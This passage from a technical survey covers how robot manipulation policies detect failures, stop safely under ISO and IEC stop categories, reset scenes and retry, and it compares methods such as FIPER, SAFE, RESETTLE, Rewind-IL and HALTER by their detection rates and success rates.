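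For every method, the researchers used the window length and threshold type that performed best across these same five tasks, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic. FIPER's windows were 25 and 50 decisions long, but the longest chair attempt had 22, so on that task the sums covered the whole attempt. This is a problem because the researchers found that sums over a whole attempt identify failures mainly because failed attempts are longer.

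The average false-alarm rate was 35%, far above the targets. One reason is that these results use a threshold computed separately for each time step, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The two threshold types that it does cover behaved differently:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each step, no guarantee | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
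| Conformal constant | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |

Even the conformal thresholds missed their targets. The paper attributes this to test scenes that were deliberately made different from the calibration scenes, and suggests that more calibration attempts, kept separate from the ones used to train the score, might help. On the real tasks, ten calibration attempts are too few to support any target below about 9%.

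### Classifiers that read the policy's internal features

*SAFE* (2025) trains its detector on failures as well as successes. When a VLA processes an image and an instruction, its final layer produces a list of numbers, called features, which the VLA uses to compute the action. *SAFE* plotted these features and found that those from failing attempts drifted into the same region, even when the tasks were different. One detector might therefore work on tasks whose failures were not in its training data.

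The detector is a small network with one or two layers that turns the features into a failure score. One version scores each decision separately and adds up the results. Another uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. For training, someone has to label each attempt as a success or a failure, but doesn't have to mark when it went wrong. The detector adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

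*SAFE* reports the chance that a randomly chosen failing attempt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, where random guessing would give 50%. Across several VLAs and simulated benchmarks, its trained network reached 77% to 78% on tasks left out of training. The best competing method, which measured distances to stored successes and failures in the same features, reached 74%. On tasks included in training, the two differed by only about one percentage point. Most of the useful information therefore seems to be in the features, and the trained network mainly helps it carry over to new tasks. Scores based on the probabilities that the VLA assigned to its own outputs did much worse, at 54% to 62% on new tasks.

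In two of the four simulated settings, measures of action disagreement slightly outperformed *SAFE* on new tasks, but they required sampling ten action chunks per decision, which slowed the VLAs by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.2.

*SAFE* also detected some failures that a motion-based stall monitor would miss. In two simulated examples, the robot missed its grasp but continued to the placing motion, and the score rose above the threshold. The drawback is that training requires examples of failure. The real-robot experiment used 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, so someone had to let a robot fail 390 times. That is acceptable with plastic cups but much less so with glassware or near people.

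### Models that watch for progress

A separate vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, can judge whether the task is advancing. Agia combines one with STAC in a system called Sentinel. STAC detects erratic behavior, and the vision-language model detects attempts that proceed smoothly but make no progress. Neither part needs failure data or task-specific training. Because the model receives a description of the task, it could in principle detect that the wrong object is in the drawer, which distance from familiar images may not reveal.

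According to *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, such models are slow and detect errors only after they have happened. *RESETTLE* measured 107 milliseconds for one check by a model with four billion parameters. Checking less often saves computing time but lets errors continue, and if the check runs in the background, the robot may have moved on before the result arrives.

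For many household tasks, though, a tenth of a second matters little next to the two-second stop in the jammed-cup example. Reliability is probably the bigger concern, because Xie and colleagues observed that general-purpose models tend to explain anomalies away, which would weaken a monitor of this kind.

### Consistent and wrong

*RESETTLE* documents seven failures in which its disagreement score never triggered an alarm because the two sampled chunks agreed too closely. In three of them, the robot knocked a bowl out of position while placing cream cheese in it, put the butter down outside the basket, or carried on after a bowl got caught against a drawer. In the other four, it gripped a pot in the wrong place, pulled at a drawer from a bad angle, picked up the wrong object, or did something other than what the instruction asked.

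This is a predictable weakness for policies trained by imitation. If a policy uses the arm's position to track progress, every sample may contain the same wrong motion. Agreement between samples shows only that the policy gives one action a high probability, and that action may still be wrong. FIPER's design has the same weakness, because steady but wrong actions keep its entropy score low, which prevents an alarm however strange the scene looks.

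How often a failing attempt raises no alarm depends heavily on the policy. With QwenPI, at most 22% of failing attempts in any category passed without an alarm. It was 76% with SmolVLA, a smaller VLA tested on a different simulated benchmark. These figures count an alarm at any point as a detection, even if it comes too late to help. In one such case, a bowl hit the drawer and fell, and the alarm came after the arm had moved on.

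Simple checks on the physical outcome can cover part of this gap. The contest-winning rule described earlier, which reopened a gripper that had closed at the wrong stage, works regardless of the policy's confidence. But someone has to anticipate each type of failure and write a rule for it.

### Choosing between false alarms and missed failures

The chance that an alarm is correct depends on how often the policy fails. Suppose that 80 out of 100 attempts would succeed, and the monitor has FIPER's average rates of 91% detection and 35% false alarms. The monitor would raise about 18 alarms on the 20 failing attempts and 28 on the 80 successful ones, so about 60% of its alarms would stop an attempt that would have succeeded.

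In the jammed-cup example, this means stopping is worthwhile only if the possible loss exceeds about 3.9 units, up from about 0.85, assuming that every real failure resembles the jam and that successful attempts carry no risk. The monitor is still worth using to prevent a hand injury, but the case for using it to protect an ordinary cup is much weaker.

The conformal band's rates would give about 14 correct alarms and 13 false ones. But the average alarm would come later by 17% of the time limit, or about ten seconds in a 60-second task. In the jammed-cup example, stopping after 12 seconds instead of 2 raises the chance of further damage from 4% to 21%.

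FIPER and FAIL-Detect measure alarm times from the start of the attempt, but the harm depends on how long after the failure the alarm comes. An alarm at second 18 is prompt if the robot failed at second 17 but late if it failed at second 5. *SAFE* comes closer to measuring this delay by having people mark when the failure happens in each failed attempt. It reports that its alarms can come early in an attempt, potentially before the failure.

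The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the robot does next. *RESETTLE* responds with a single corrective movement and then returns control to the policy, so an unnecessary alarm often does little harm, though too many still do. Lowering QwenPI's threshold from the 95th to the 85th percentile raised its success rate with altered starting poses from 82.4% to 84.2%, compared with 61.0% without the system. With noisy camera images, the same change cut the success rate from 86.9% to 79.5%, below the 86.2% that the policy achieved with no monitor.

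## How is a moving robot stopped without causing new harm?

After an alarm, the program running the policy, the robot's own controller, or a person pressing the emergency stop button can stop the robot. The wrong kind of stop can spill a drink the robot is carrying, leave a person's hand trapped, or make a legged robot fall over.

### Three ways to stop an arm

The mildest way to stop a robot is to pause the policy software. The program stops requesting action chunks, discards the rest of the current one and leaves the motors on, so the policy can resume at once. But the pause depends on the same computer, and often the same program, that may have just gone wrong, so it won't work if that program has frozen.

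The arm's behavior after a freeze depends on the robot's controller, a separate computer that turns commands into motor currents. If the commands are target positions, the arm usually moves to the last target and holds there. If they are speeds, the arm may keep moving at the last speed unless the controller stops it when commands are missing. Railways had a similar rule for the small explosive charges that warned drivers of an obstruction. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, quotes an 1898 rule book under which drivers had to treat silence after the bang as a danger signal.

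The robot's controller triggers a protective stop, for example when a joint exceeds its speed limit. Under the ISO definition used by the OPC Foundation, an industrial software body, the robot stops for safety reasons but keeps its place in the program, which makes a restart easier. Universal Robots, a maker of robot arms, reports that users can't disable the core safety functions of its arms, and that the testing company TÜV Rheinland has certified those functions.

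A protective stop should still work when the policy crashes or outputs nonsense, as long as the controller measures something that reveals the danger. Engineers can also let a failure detector request a protective stop. This makes the braking dependable, but whether the robot stops when it should still depends on the detector's accuracy.

*Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) requires that a single human action trigger an emergency stop and that the stop override all other functions in every operating mode. No start command may work until someone deliberately resets the device, which here means releasing the button, not rearranging the scene. The reset itself must not start the machine. An emergency stop therefore ends an automatic retry loop, because a person must reset the device before another attempt can begin.

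Like a pause, an emergency stop can fail to happen, and ISO treats it as a complement to other safeguards, not a replacement for them. Perez describes a death that shows why. In February 2026, an escalator at a Massachusetts train station caught a man's clothing, which tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. After a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, the same escalator trapped a second person, and someone stopped it within about two minutes. That was much faster, but it would still be too slow to prevent most of the avoidable damage in the jammed-cup example, which happens in under a minute.

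### Cutting the power or keeping it on

Stops also differ in what happens to the motors' power. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, *Safety of machinery* (2016), defines three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* applies them to a robot arm, and ISO 13850 lists the first two for emergency stops.

| Category | How the arm stops | Motor power afterwards | Listed for emergency stops? |
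|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off immediately | Off | Yes |
| 1 | The arm brakes under control, then the power goes off | Off | Yes |
| 2 | The arm brakes under control | On | No |

In a category 0 stop, each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. An arm lowering a cup into a drawer could swing sideways into the drawer's edge. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path while it slows down. Universal Robots uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or the safety controls develop a fault. This makes sense because a controlled stop relies on the controls that may have failed.

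Designers choose the stop category through a risk assessment. Category 2 is usually the most convenient for a retry loop because the arm holds its pose and can retreat or try again without powering up. But a powered arm can move again if something else goes wrong. ISO's *Robotics*, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, includes a safety function called monitored standstill, which checks that a powered robot stays still.

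The same standard has separate requirements for emergency, protective and normal stops, for loss of power and for restarting, and it covers limits on stopping time and distance. BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the identical British version, notes that the European countries bound by the standard must withdraw conflicting national ones by March 2027. The standard applies to industrial robots in places such as factories, warehouses and laboratories, but excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can reach. It may therefore cover an arm practicing with cups in a laboratory, but would not cover the same arm sold for use in a kitchen.

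### How far the arm travels before it stops

Whatever the category, the arm keeps moving for a while. Suppose it travels at speed $v$ when something goes wrong. During the reaction time $t_r$, which runs from the failure to the start of braking, it covers a distance $v t_r$. It then slows at a constant deceleration $a$, which takes $v/a$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, and so covers another $v^2/2a$. The total is

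$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 5 m/s², an arm moving at 1 m/s travels 0.40 m before it stops: 0.30 m before braking and 0.10 m while braking. At 0.25 m/s, it travels about 0.08 m, more than 90% of it before the brakes act. A faster reaction therefore shortens a slow arm's stopping distance, while stronger brakes hardly help.

Action chunks can considerably lengthen the time it takes to react to a failure. *Rho*'s policy executes eight actions before it receives a new image. At an assumed ten actions per second, a monitor that checks only those images gets a new one every 0.8 seconds. If a failure occurs just after one image, the monitor can't detect it until the next. A rule that needs two high scores in a row, like *RESETTLE*'s, may need two more images.

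| Longest wait for an alarm | Total reaction time | Distance from 0.25 m/s | Distance from 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 0.3 s | 0.08 m | 0.40 m |
| One new image | 1.1 s | 0.28 m | 1.20 m |
| Two new images | 1.9 s | 0.48 m | 2.00 m |

These are worst cases. On average, a failure occurs halfway between two images, which shortens each of the longer waits by 0.4 seconds. The distances also assume that the arm keeps its speed and hits nothing, which may not hold for the last figure because many tabletop arms can't reach that far. Slow calculations add to the delay. If the arm keeps moving at 0.25 m/s during the 1.45 seconds STAC takes for its 256 samples, it travels another 0.36 m.

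A second delay arises if the program that sends actions to the robot checks for stop requests only between chunks. Even an operator who clicks "pause" may then wait up to 0.8 seconds. Checking before every action reduces this wait to a tenth of a second at the assumed rate. Sending the request straight to the robot's controller avoids the queue. The controller can also enforce force and speed limits without waiting for an image, so these limits can provide the fastest response to a collision.

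The formula gives only a first estimate. A heavy load or an outstretched arm can reduce the deceleration, and the robot may not follow a straight line during a category 0 stop. ISO 10218-1 therefore has a mandatory annex on measuring a robot's stopping time and distance.

### When the stop itself does harm

Braking as hard as possible shortens a machine's stopping distance but jolts whatever it is carrying. Perez describes two ways of stopping the escalators on Washington's Metro. The ordinary "glide stop" slows the steps gently to a halt within 60 inches (about 1.5 m) so that riders don't pitch forward. The emergency stop is immediate and can injure riders. For years, the transit authority avoided publicizing the emergency stop buttons for fear that pranksters would press them and make people fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled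 them.

If the escalator runs at 0.5 m/s, a glide stop that uses the full distance needs a deceleration of only about 0.08 m/s², roughly a sixtieth of the robot arm's. Sudden braking can disturb a drink carried by a robot just as it can unbalance a standing passenger. Braking at 5 m/s² affects the drink like tilting the cup by 27 degrees. Stopping from 1 m/s at that rate takes only a fifth of a second, so the drink may just slosh, but a full cup would probably spill. Braking at 1 m/s² reduces the equivalent tilt to about 6 degrees.

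Gentle braking adds little to the stopping distance of a slow arm. Reducing the deceleration from 5 to 1 m/s² adds 2.5 cm at 0.25 m/s, but 40 cm at 1 m/s, which could be enough for the arm to hit someone's face.

This suggests that the type of stop should depend on the alarm. In the earlier example with FIPER's average rates, about 60% of alarms would interrupt an attempt that was going well. A gentle stop suits such uncertain alarms, especially at low speed, while a collision or an exceeded safety limit justifies a hard one. ISO 13850, however, requires that a person be able to press the emergency button without first weighing the consequences, so the designer has to weigh them in advance.

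### When standing still is dangerous

A robot at rest can still do harm, and the right response depends on what it is holding or touching.

If cutting the power opens the gripper, the robot drops whatever it is holding. ISO 13850 notes that some equipment, such as magnetic clamps and brakes, may have to keep working during an emergency stop. A gripper that needs power to hold an object is another example.

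A software pause could leave a robot pressing on a person it has trapped. Suppose an arm has trapped someone's hand against the drawer, and its last target lies 3 cm beyond the point where the hand blocked it. A controller that "holds position" by steering toward that target keeps pushing. If it behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per meter, it presses with 150 newtons, more than the 140 that ISO/TS 15066 allows on the back of the hand after the first half second.

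Setting the arm's target to its actual position removes that push, and backing the arm off a few centimeters would free the hand, provided nobody is behind the arm. Cutting the power may not help, because the brakes can lock the arm around the hand. ISO 13850 requires that an emergency stop not hinder the release of trapped people, and it allows the stop to include reversing the motion. ISO 10218-1 also covers moving a robot without motor power, so that people can free someone by hand.

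If a robot arm freezes while holding a pan of oil over a lit burner, the oil keeps getting hotter. The OPC Foundation defines a safe state as a state "of the robot" that is free of hazards, but here the hazard is in the pan and the stove. Perez similarly criticizes the EU's AI Act for requiring that high-risk AI systems be able to halt "in a safe state" without specifying what counts as one.

Chemical plants have the same difficulty on a larger scale. As Perez explains, an abrupt halt can cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order. The robot with the pan might likewise turn off the burner, set the pan on a heatproof surface and then stop its arm. ISO 13850 lets one emergency stop cover a group of machines, so the robot's button could also turn off the burner.

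Moving the pan is the difficult part. A policy that has just failed is a poor choice for carrying hot oil to safety. A fixed movement that engineers have already tested is more dependable, but it depends on the gripper holding the pan firmly and the path being clear. If either condition is not met, stopping the arm, turning off the burner and calling a person is probably the best remaining option.

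### Robots that fall without power

A two-legged robot must keep making small corrections with its motors to stay upright, even when standing still, so cutting the power can make it fall. Stopping a 60-kilogram humanoid walking at 1 m/s removes 30 joules of kinetic energy, but if it falls and its center of mass drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases about 470 joules, nearly sixteen times as much.

None of the three stop categories is enough by itself to prevent a fall. In a Category 0 stop, the robot falls immediately. In a Category 1 stop, it falls a moment later unless it sits or kneels during the controlled phase. A Category 2 stop keeps it upright only while the balance software works, and a fault in that software may be the reason for the stop.

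BSI notes in a proposal for a new standard that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, while the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively. These robots are already in use at industrial sites. ISO's draft standard for them, ISO 25785-1, covers legged, wheeled and other robots that could become unstable without power.

ISO lists the text as a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements may still change. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, a page by the robot component maker Novanta, says work began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, which points to publication around mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European version that began in January 2026. ISO plans a second part on integrating these robots into workplaces. Both parts concern industrial use, so a humanoid that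 carries cups around a home would need a different standard, and ISO gives ISO 13482 as an example.

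## How is the scene put back, and to which point?

A safe stop leaves the task unfinished and the objects wherever the failure put them. Before the robot tries again, someone or something has to decide whether to move the objects or only the arm, and how far back in the task to go.

### Retrying a slip or restoring an object

Zhao and colleagues choose between retrying and restoring based on the objects alone. If the policy could still finish the task with the objects where they are, the robot only has to retry, wherever its arm is. If it couldn't, for example because the cup has toppled, the robot must first restore the object. After a missed grasp, the robot therefore only retries, even if the arm has already carried its empty gripper to the drawer.

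FLARE changes the training data so that the policy doesn't use the arm's position to infer progress. A program inserts a random arm movement between two stages of a demonstration, then a movement back to where the next stage begins. The policy trains on the movement back and everything after it, but not on the random movement. Its training data therefore includes the cup on the counter with the arm in many different places, and it learns to grasp the cup from all of them.

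For failures that need a reset, the team recorded 20 demonstrations of restoring each object and expanded them to 500 simulated variations. An AI model that interprets images determines when the robot switches from its work to one of these reset skills. The team tested the parts separately on simulated coffee making and three-piece assembly, each at two levels of difficulty, with 50 attempts per level.

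| Version | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 60.5% |
| With reset skills only | 65.5% |
| With retry training only | 70.0% |
| With both | 73.5% |
| With both, and a person choosing the reset | 80.5% |

Adding reset skills to retry training improved results by 3.5 percentage points when the AI model chose the reset and by 10.5 when a person did. Much of the possible benefit was therefore lost when the model chose what to restore. Some resets were also harder to carry out. The robot reset the coffee machine's lid in 84% of attempts but the coffee pod in only 24%, because it often had to grasp a toppled pod and turn it upright.

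### Who or what moves the objects

A person can put back almost anything, but must be present and may have to reach into the arm's workspace. *From Rollout to Reset* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared manual resets with three automatic methods on a real arm. The four tasks each had several steps, such as opening a drawer, putting a lemon inside and closing it. Each automatic method reset the scene after 100 attempts.

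| Reset method | Scenes restored | Attempts that needed a person | Seconds per attempt | Operator minutes in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | – | 100 | 53 | 88 |
| One learned reset policy per task | 52% | 46 | 104 | 44 |
| Planning agent with computed movements | 65% | 34 | 137 | 29 |
| Planning agent with learned skills | 76% | 25 | 121 | 24 |

Every automatic method was slower than a person but took up less of the person's time. The operator minutes are probably too low, because they include one manual reset for each call for help but not the wait. Zhou and colleagues assume that an on-call person takes 30 minutes to respond by day and eight hours at night. That delay matters for safety if the stopped scene is still dangerous. In the earlier example of a cup left balancing on the drawer, waiting 30 minutes instead of ten would raise the total chance of damage from 47% to 84%.

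The simplest automatic method is a script, a fixed sequence of movements. It works when the object can only be in a few places. Zhou and colleagues use scripts to return a drawer to its starting position, but a script like that would miss a cup that had rolled away.

A learned reset policy can respond to where the object is. The demonstrations for AutoEval's reset policies take under two hours to record and start from the scenes left by both successful and failed attempts. Zhou and colleagues deploy a reset policy only when it succeeds more than 95% of the time, and they still measured a 96% success rate after two months and roughly 200 hours of use. They estimate that the 24-hour run described earlier took three minutes of human work, compared with about 16 hours for a person running the same attempts by hand.

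At 95% reliability, about 42 of that day's 850 resets would fail. AutoEval calls a person after about three failed tries in a row. If each try were independent, three straight failures would happen about once every nine days. The three calls for help that day suggest that most of the remaining problems were ones that retrying couldn't fix, such as a failed motor that had let the arm fall onto the table.

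AutoEval's scenes were also easy to restore. The team taped the drawer and the cloth to the table, and each task had a single step, so an attempt could end in only a few ways. In Jiang and colleagues' multi-step tasks, a policy could fail at any step and leave a different arrangement each time. This variety probably explains most of the drop from 95% to 52% when Jiang's team trained reset policies in the AutoEval style.

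Their own system, HALTER, uses short learned skills instead, such as closing the drawer or putting the lemon back on its plate. Every two seconds during an attempt, it records how the objects are arranged, for example that the lemon is in the drawer. A language model uses this record to plan a sequence of skills. After each skill, the system checks for the expected change and calls a person if the change has not happened. On three new tasks with the same objects, HALTER restored 74.7% of scenes without further training, compared with 1.3% for the single-task reset policies.

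When the planning agent used computed movements instead of learned skills, the robot worked out a grasp and a path once and then followed them without correction. This was less reliable overall, but on a task with a heavy-looking stock pot it restored 72% of scenes, compared with 48% for the learned skills.

### Undoing the task in reverse

Another way to plan a reset is to reverse the task's steps. In *RADAR* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model writes the task and its reset together, and the reset undoes the last step first. If the robot put a cube in a box and closed the lid, it must open the lid before taking out the cube. *RADAR* acknowledges that the chance of completing a whole cycle is roughly the chance of completing the task times the chance of completing the reset. It gives no comparable measure of reset reliability, because the simulator restored the scene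 between the reported trials.

*RoboClaw* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a reverse policy for each skill. Across four tasks with small household items, these policies succeeded in 36 to 43 of 50 attempts. The system starts a reverse policy only after the forward skill has succeeded, so the policy begins from the arrangement it was trained to undo. A safety loop, however, has to reset the scene after failures, when a cup may be on the floor instead of in a drawer and the reverse policy may no longer apply.

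After a failed task or a failed reset, *RADAR* replans, treating the disturbed scene as the start of a new task. This suits a robot collecting varied practice data, but it helps little if the robot still has to put the cup away. In *CRONOS* (2026), a benchmark for robots that practice without a reset after every attempt, the success rate peaked right after each scene reset and then declined, which suggests that disorder builds up when nobody restores the scene. One remedy it tests is a rule that triggers a reset when an object falls off the table or leaves the robot's reach.

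### Resets that only appear to work

An automatic reset needs a check at the end. Rejecting a good reset only wastes some time, whereas accepting a bad one starts the next attempt in a scene the policy may not be able to handle.

In 100 resets each, the check was wrong 22 times for the AutoEval-style policies and nine times for HALTER. If a person stepped in whenever the check rejected a reset, and only then, the counts in the table imply that the check accepted about 12 bad resets for the AutoEval-style policies and about four for HALTER.

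Failed resets can also inflate a success rate. In 50 attempts at putting a toy eggplant in a sink, Zhou and colleagues found three that AutoEval had wrongly scored as successes after a reset failed.

Cameras cannot always show the full state of a scene, because a closed drawer looks the same with or without a lemon in it. HALTER therefore keeps the record it made before the drawer closed. When Jiang and colleagues updated that record too rarely, the share of scenes restored on the lemon task fell from 88% to 48%.

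### Returning to the hardest phase

ENPIRE's reset routine does the earlier steps of a task so that an attempt can start at the hardest phase. In the pin task, it picks up a pin, turns it the right way and holds it over the hole before the policy takes over. Xiao and colleagues had AI coding agents write such routines from existing tools for locating objects, planning grasps and avoiding collisions. People gave feedback while the agents built each routine, but the same routine then ran on every robot without further help.

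The reset routine for fitting a graphics card into a computer is more complicated. The robot locates the slot, pulls the card out and carries it to a starting position, using the gripper's torque readings to detect slipping. A cap on grip force makes a misaligned attempt stall instead of breaking a part, which matters because eight robot stations run unattended.

A deployed robot could split the task the same way, with tested code doing the easy part and the policy doing the precise part. But the policy's success rate would then depend on whether the code had delivered the pin correctly.

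### Rewind-IL: detecting a failure and choosing a checkpoint

ENPIRE fixes the return point for each task in advance, while Rewind-IL chooses one from a prepared list of checkpoints as the robot runs.

It works with policies that produce a new action chunk at every step and blend it with earlier chunks that cover the same moments. Its failure score, TIDE (temporal inter-chunk discrepancy estimate), is the average squared difference between the new chunk and the blended plan from one step earlier:

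$$\text{TIDE}_t = \frac{1}{TD}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\left(\hat A_{t-1,\tau,d}-\tilde A_{t,\tau,d}\right)^2$$

Here $\hat A_{t-1}$ is the earlier plan, $\tilde A_t$ is the new chunk, $T$ is the number of future steps they share, and $D$ is the number of values in each action. If the cup slips from the gripper, the next image may lead to a very different plan, which makes the score jump. TIDE resembles STAC but needs one chunk per step, while STAC samples many. *Rewind-IL*'s monitoring takes less than 0.2 milliseconds.

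The alarm threshold is the 99.9th percentile of scores pooled across all time steps of ten successful attempts. Like other pooled thresholds, it doesn't limit false alarms to 0.1% of attempts. On six real-world two-armed tasks, TIDE detected 92% of failing attempts on average and raised a false alarm on 2% of successful ones. Lowering the threshold to the 95th percentile cut balanced accuracy from 95% to 51%, because harmless jumps between stages set off the alarm.

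The checkpoints come from the training demonstrations. Before deployment, a vision-language model marks moments in each video when the robot has clearly completed a step, such as just after a grasp closes. The policy's image-processing network converts the marked frames into lists of numbers. For each checkpoint, the program keeps the most typical example rather than an average of all the examples, which might match no real situation. On a simulated fridge task with two valid orders for closing the doors, using the average cut the success rate from 70% to 62%.

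During an attempt, the program compares the current state with every checkpoint. When the similarity to one of them peaks and then fails to rise for 30 steps (one second), the program counts that checkpoint as passed and uses it as the return point until the robot passes another. The return point can also move backward. If someone reopens a drawer that the robot has just closed, the scene again resembles an earlier checkpoint, and the program can make that one the return point.

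When the alarm sounds, the arms move directly to the joint positions recorded at the return point. The program then deletes the queued actions and the earlier chunks. Otherwise, the policy would blend its new plan with predictions made for the failed situation, which could pull the arms back toward the same mistake.

### Why the return point mattered more than the detector

The researchers ran each version 20 times per task, or 120 times in all, both normally and with deliberate disturbance. In the disturbed runs, an operator moved objects or reopened drawers until a step visibly failed, then left the robot alone.

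| Detector and response | Normal success rate | Success rate with disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| No detector or recovery | 66.7% | 18.3% |
| TIDE, rewinding until the alarm clears | 66.7% | 20.8% |
| FAIL-Detect, returning to a checkpoint | 74.2% | 67.5% |
| TIDE, returning to a checkpoint | 80.0% | 76.7% |

With disturbance, replacing TIDE with FAIL-Detect lowered performance by about 9 percentage points. Keeping TIDE but rewinding only until the alarm cleared lowered it by about 56 points, which removed almost all of the benefit.

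*Rewind-IL* explains that the shorter rewind leaves the robot on the path that led to the failure. The alarm clears once successive plans agree again, but they can agree on the wrong action. If the gripper has missed the cup and the arm is above the drawer, moving back a few centimeters may clear the alarm, but a policy that judges progress by the arm's position will still try to lower a cup it isn't holding. Returning to a checkpoint before the grasp puts the arm where the policy has learned to reach for the cup.

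Detectors still matter despite this result. Both of the detectors tested with checkpoints were reasonably good, and no return point helps if the detector misses the failure. In towel folding, the policy's plans vary even when the folding succeeds, so TIDE caught only half of the failures, and the success rate in normal runs rose only from 60% to 65%.

The method also needs a clear path, because the arms move straight to the checkpoint and could hit anything in between. The paper reports that nothing was in the way in its tasks, and suggests using a motion planner or reversing the recent movements in cluttered spaces. Reversing is usually safer because the arm has just traveled that path, although an object may have fallen into it since.

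Rewinding also requires an intact scene, because *Rewind-IL* moves only the robot. It is in effect an arm retreat with a carefully chosen destination. The policy can still repeat the step if an operator has nudged an object or someone has reopened a drawer, but not if a cup has toppled or broken. The method doesn't check whether the scene is intact before restarting, and the paper leaves such a check to future work.

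### CycleVLA: returning to the start of a subtask

*CycleVLA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides the task into subtasks and trains the policy to estimate its progress through each one. When the estimate reaches 90%, a general-purpose vision-language model examines images from two cameras. It either lets the robot continue or sends it back to the earliest subtask that restores whatever is missing. For example, if the cup fell while the arm was carrying it, the robot goes back to the start of grasping instead of the start of carrying.

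The robot returns by replaying its recorded movements in reverse, and the objects again stay where they are. For the retry, the policy generates eight action chunks and the program picks the one closest on average to the others. This filters out odd samples, but wouldn't help if the policy were consistently wrong.

On three real tasks with 15 attempts each, the average success rate rose from 80% to 91%. The team also caused errors by hand, such as by moving a plate just as the robot was about to put an apple on it, and the system corrected about 80% of them. They introduced them shortly before the 90% check because the policy usually adapted to earlier changes without help. The tests therefore don't show what happens when the arm jams early in a subtask and keeps pushing until the check is due. *Rewind-IL* has an advantage here because it checks at every step, but CycleVLA's model can reason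 about which object is missing.

In an experiment on LIBERO, the success rate depended on the response to an alarm. Without any correction, the policy succeeded in 89.3% of attempts. When Ma and colleagues ended every attempt in which the vision-language model predicted failure, the rate fell to 79.7%, so many of the alarms were false. They suspect that the model tends to agree that something is wrong when asked to look for a failure. When the same model sent the robot back to retry instead, the rate was 95.3%.

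### How far back to go

Returning to a later point in the task means the robot repeats fewer steps that could fail, but it works only if the objects are where that stage requires them. Suppose the policy grasps the cup successfully 90% of the time, carries it without dropping it 95% of the time and lowers it correctly 80% of the time. After a full reset, the robot must repeat all three steps, and all three succeed in about 68% of attempts. If the reset works 76% of the time, as HALTER's did, the overall chance of success falls to 52%.

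Returning to the moment before the robot lowers the cup gives an 80% chance of success if the cup is still in the gripper and none if it isn't. This is better than starting again from the counter only when the chance that the gripper still holds the cup is above 65%. A gripper sensor that confirms the grip would make the later starting point worthwhile, but a robot without one may do better to start again from the counter.

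## What should a restart limit do to the success rate?

A good restart point improves the robot's chances on the next attempt, and the restart limit caps how many more attempts it gets. Under ideal conditions, the limit's effect on the success rate is easy to calculate.

### Attempts with equal chances

Suppose the robot puts the cup in the drawer with probability $p$ on every attempt. Each failure leads to a full reset, and the outcome of one attempt has no effect on the next. With a limit of $R$ restarts, the task fails only if all $K = R + 1$ attempts fail, which has probability $(1-p)^K$, so

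$$P(\text{success}) = 1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p = 0.6$, the success rate is 60% for one attempt, 84% for two and 93.6% for three. A fourth attempt adds less than four percentage points, because few tasks are still unfinished by then.

The formula holds only if each reset restores the scene. In *RoboRecover* (2026), a benchmark that starts policies from states disturbed by earlier robot actions, all six policies succeeded at least 85% of the time from ordinary start states, but the best succeeded only 64% of the time from disturbed ones. If the cup robot only retracts its arm, and each retry then has a 30% chance of success, three attempts succeed $1 - 0.4 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 = 80.4\%$ of the time. In *FAR*, Hao, Syed and colleagues (2026) left the objects where they were between attempts, and allowing up to five attempts raised average success from 47% to only 59%, while the formula predicts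 about 95%.

### Scenes that differ in difficulty

Even a perfect reset doesn't make attempts independent if some scenes are harder than others. The three cases below have the same success rate on a single attempt.

| Chance of success in each scene | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% in every scene | 60% | 84% | 93.6% |
| 95% in half the scenes, 25% in the other half | 60% | 71.8% | 78.9% |
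| 100% in 60% of scenes, 0% in the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In the middle case, most failures come from hard scenes. After one failure, the chance that the scene is hard rises from 50% to 94%, so the next attempt succeeds only 29% of the time. A tester who runs each scene once can't tell the three cases apart, so they can't predict how restarts will affect the success rate.

The shirt-folding tests by Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest how large the effect can be on a real robot. One policy succeeded in 72% of its runs, so the simple formula gives a 98% success rate with three attempts. But all its failures came from two of the five layouts, where it succeeded in only three of ten runs. If each layout keeps its own success rate, three attempts succeed at most 86% of the time. This estimate is rough because each layout had only five runs.

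The same thing happens outside robotics. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) studied a small language model that solved competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. Based on its measured success rate for each problem, the model would solve 61% of the problems within ten tries. It would solve 96% if all the problems were equally hard, but it almost never solved 44 of the 128.

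The bottom row of the table can describe a policy as well as a set of scenes. *Remember What Changes the Odds* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a deterministic policy, which always gives the same output for the same input. If a failed attempt leaves that input unchanged, the policy repeats the failed strategy. When its strategy is right in 60% of cases, the success rate stays at 60% even with unlimited retries, and a task with two such steps succeeds at most 36% of the time. An exact reset makes this worse because it recreates the input that led to the failure. Policies that generate actions from random noise can avoid this repetition if some of their samples use a different strategy.

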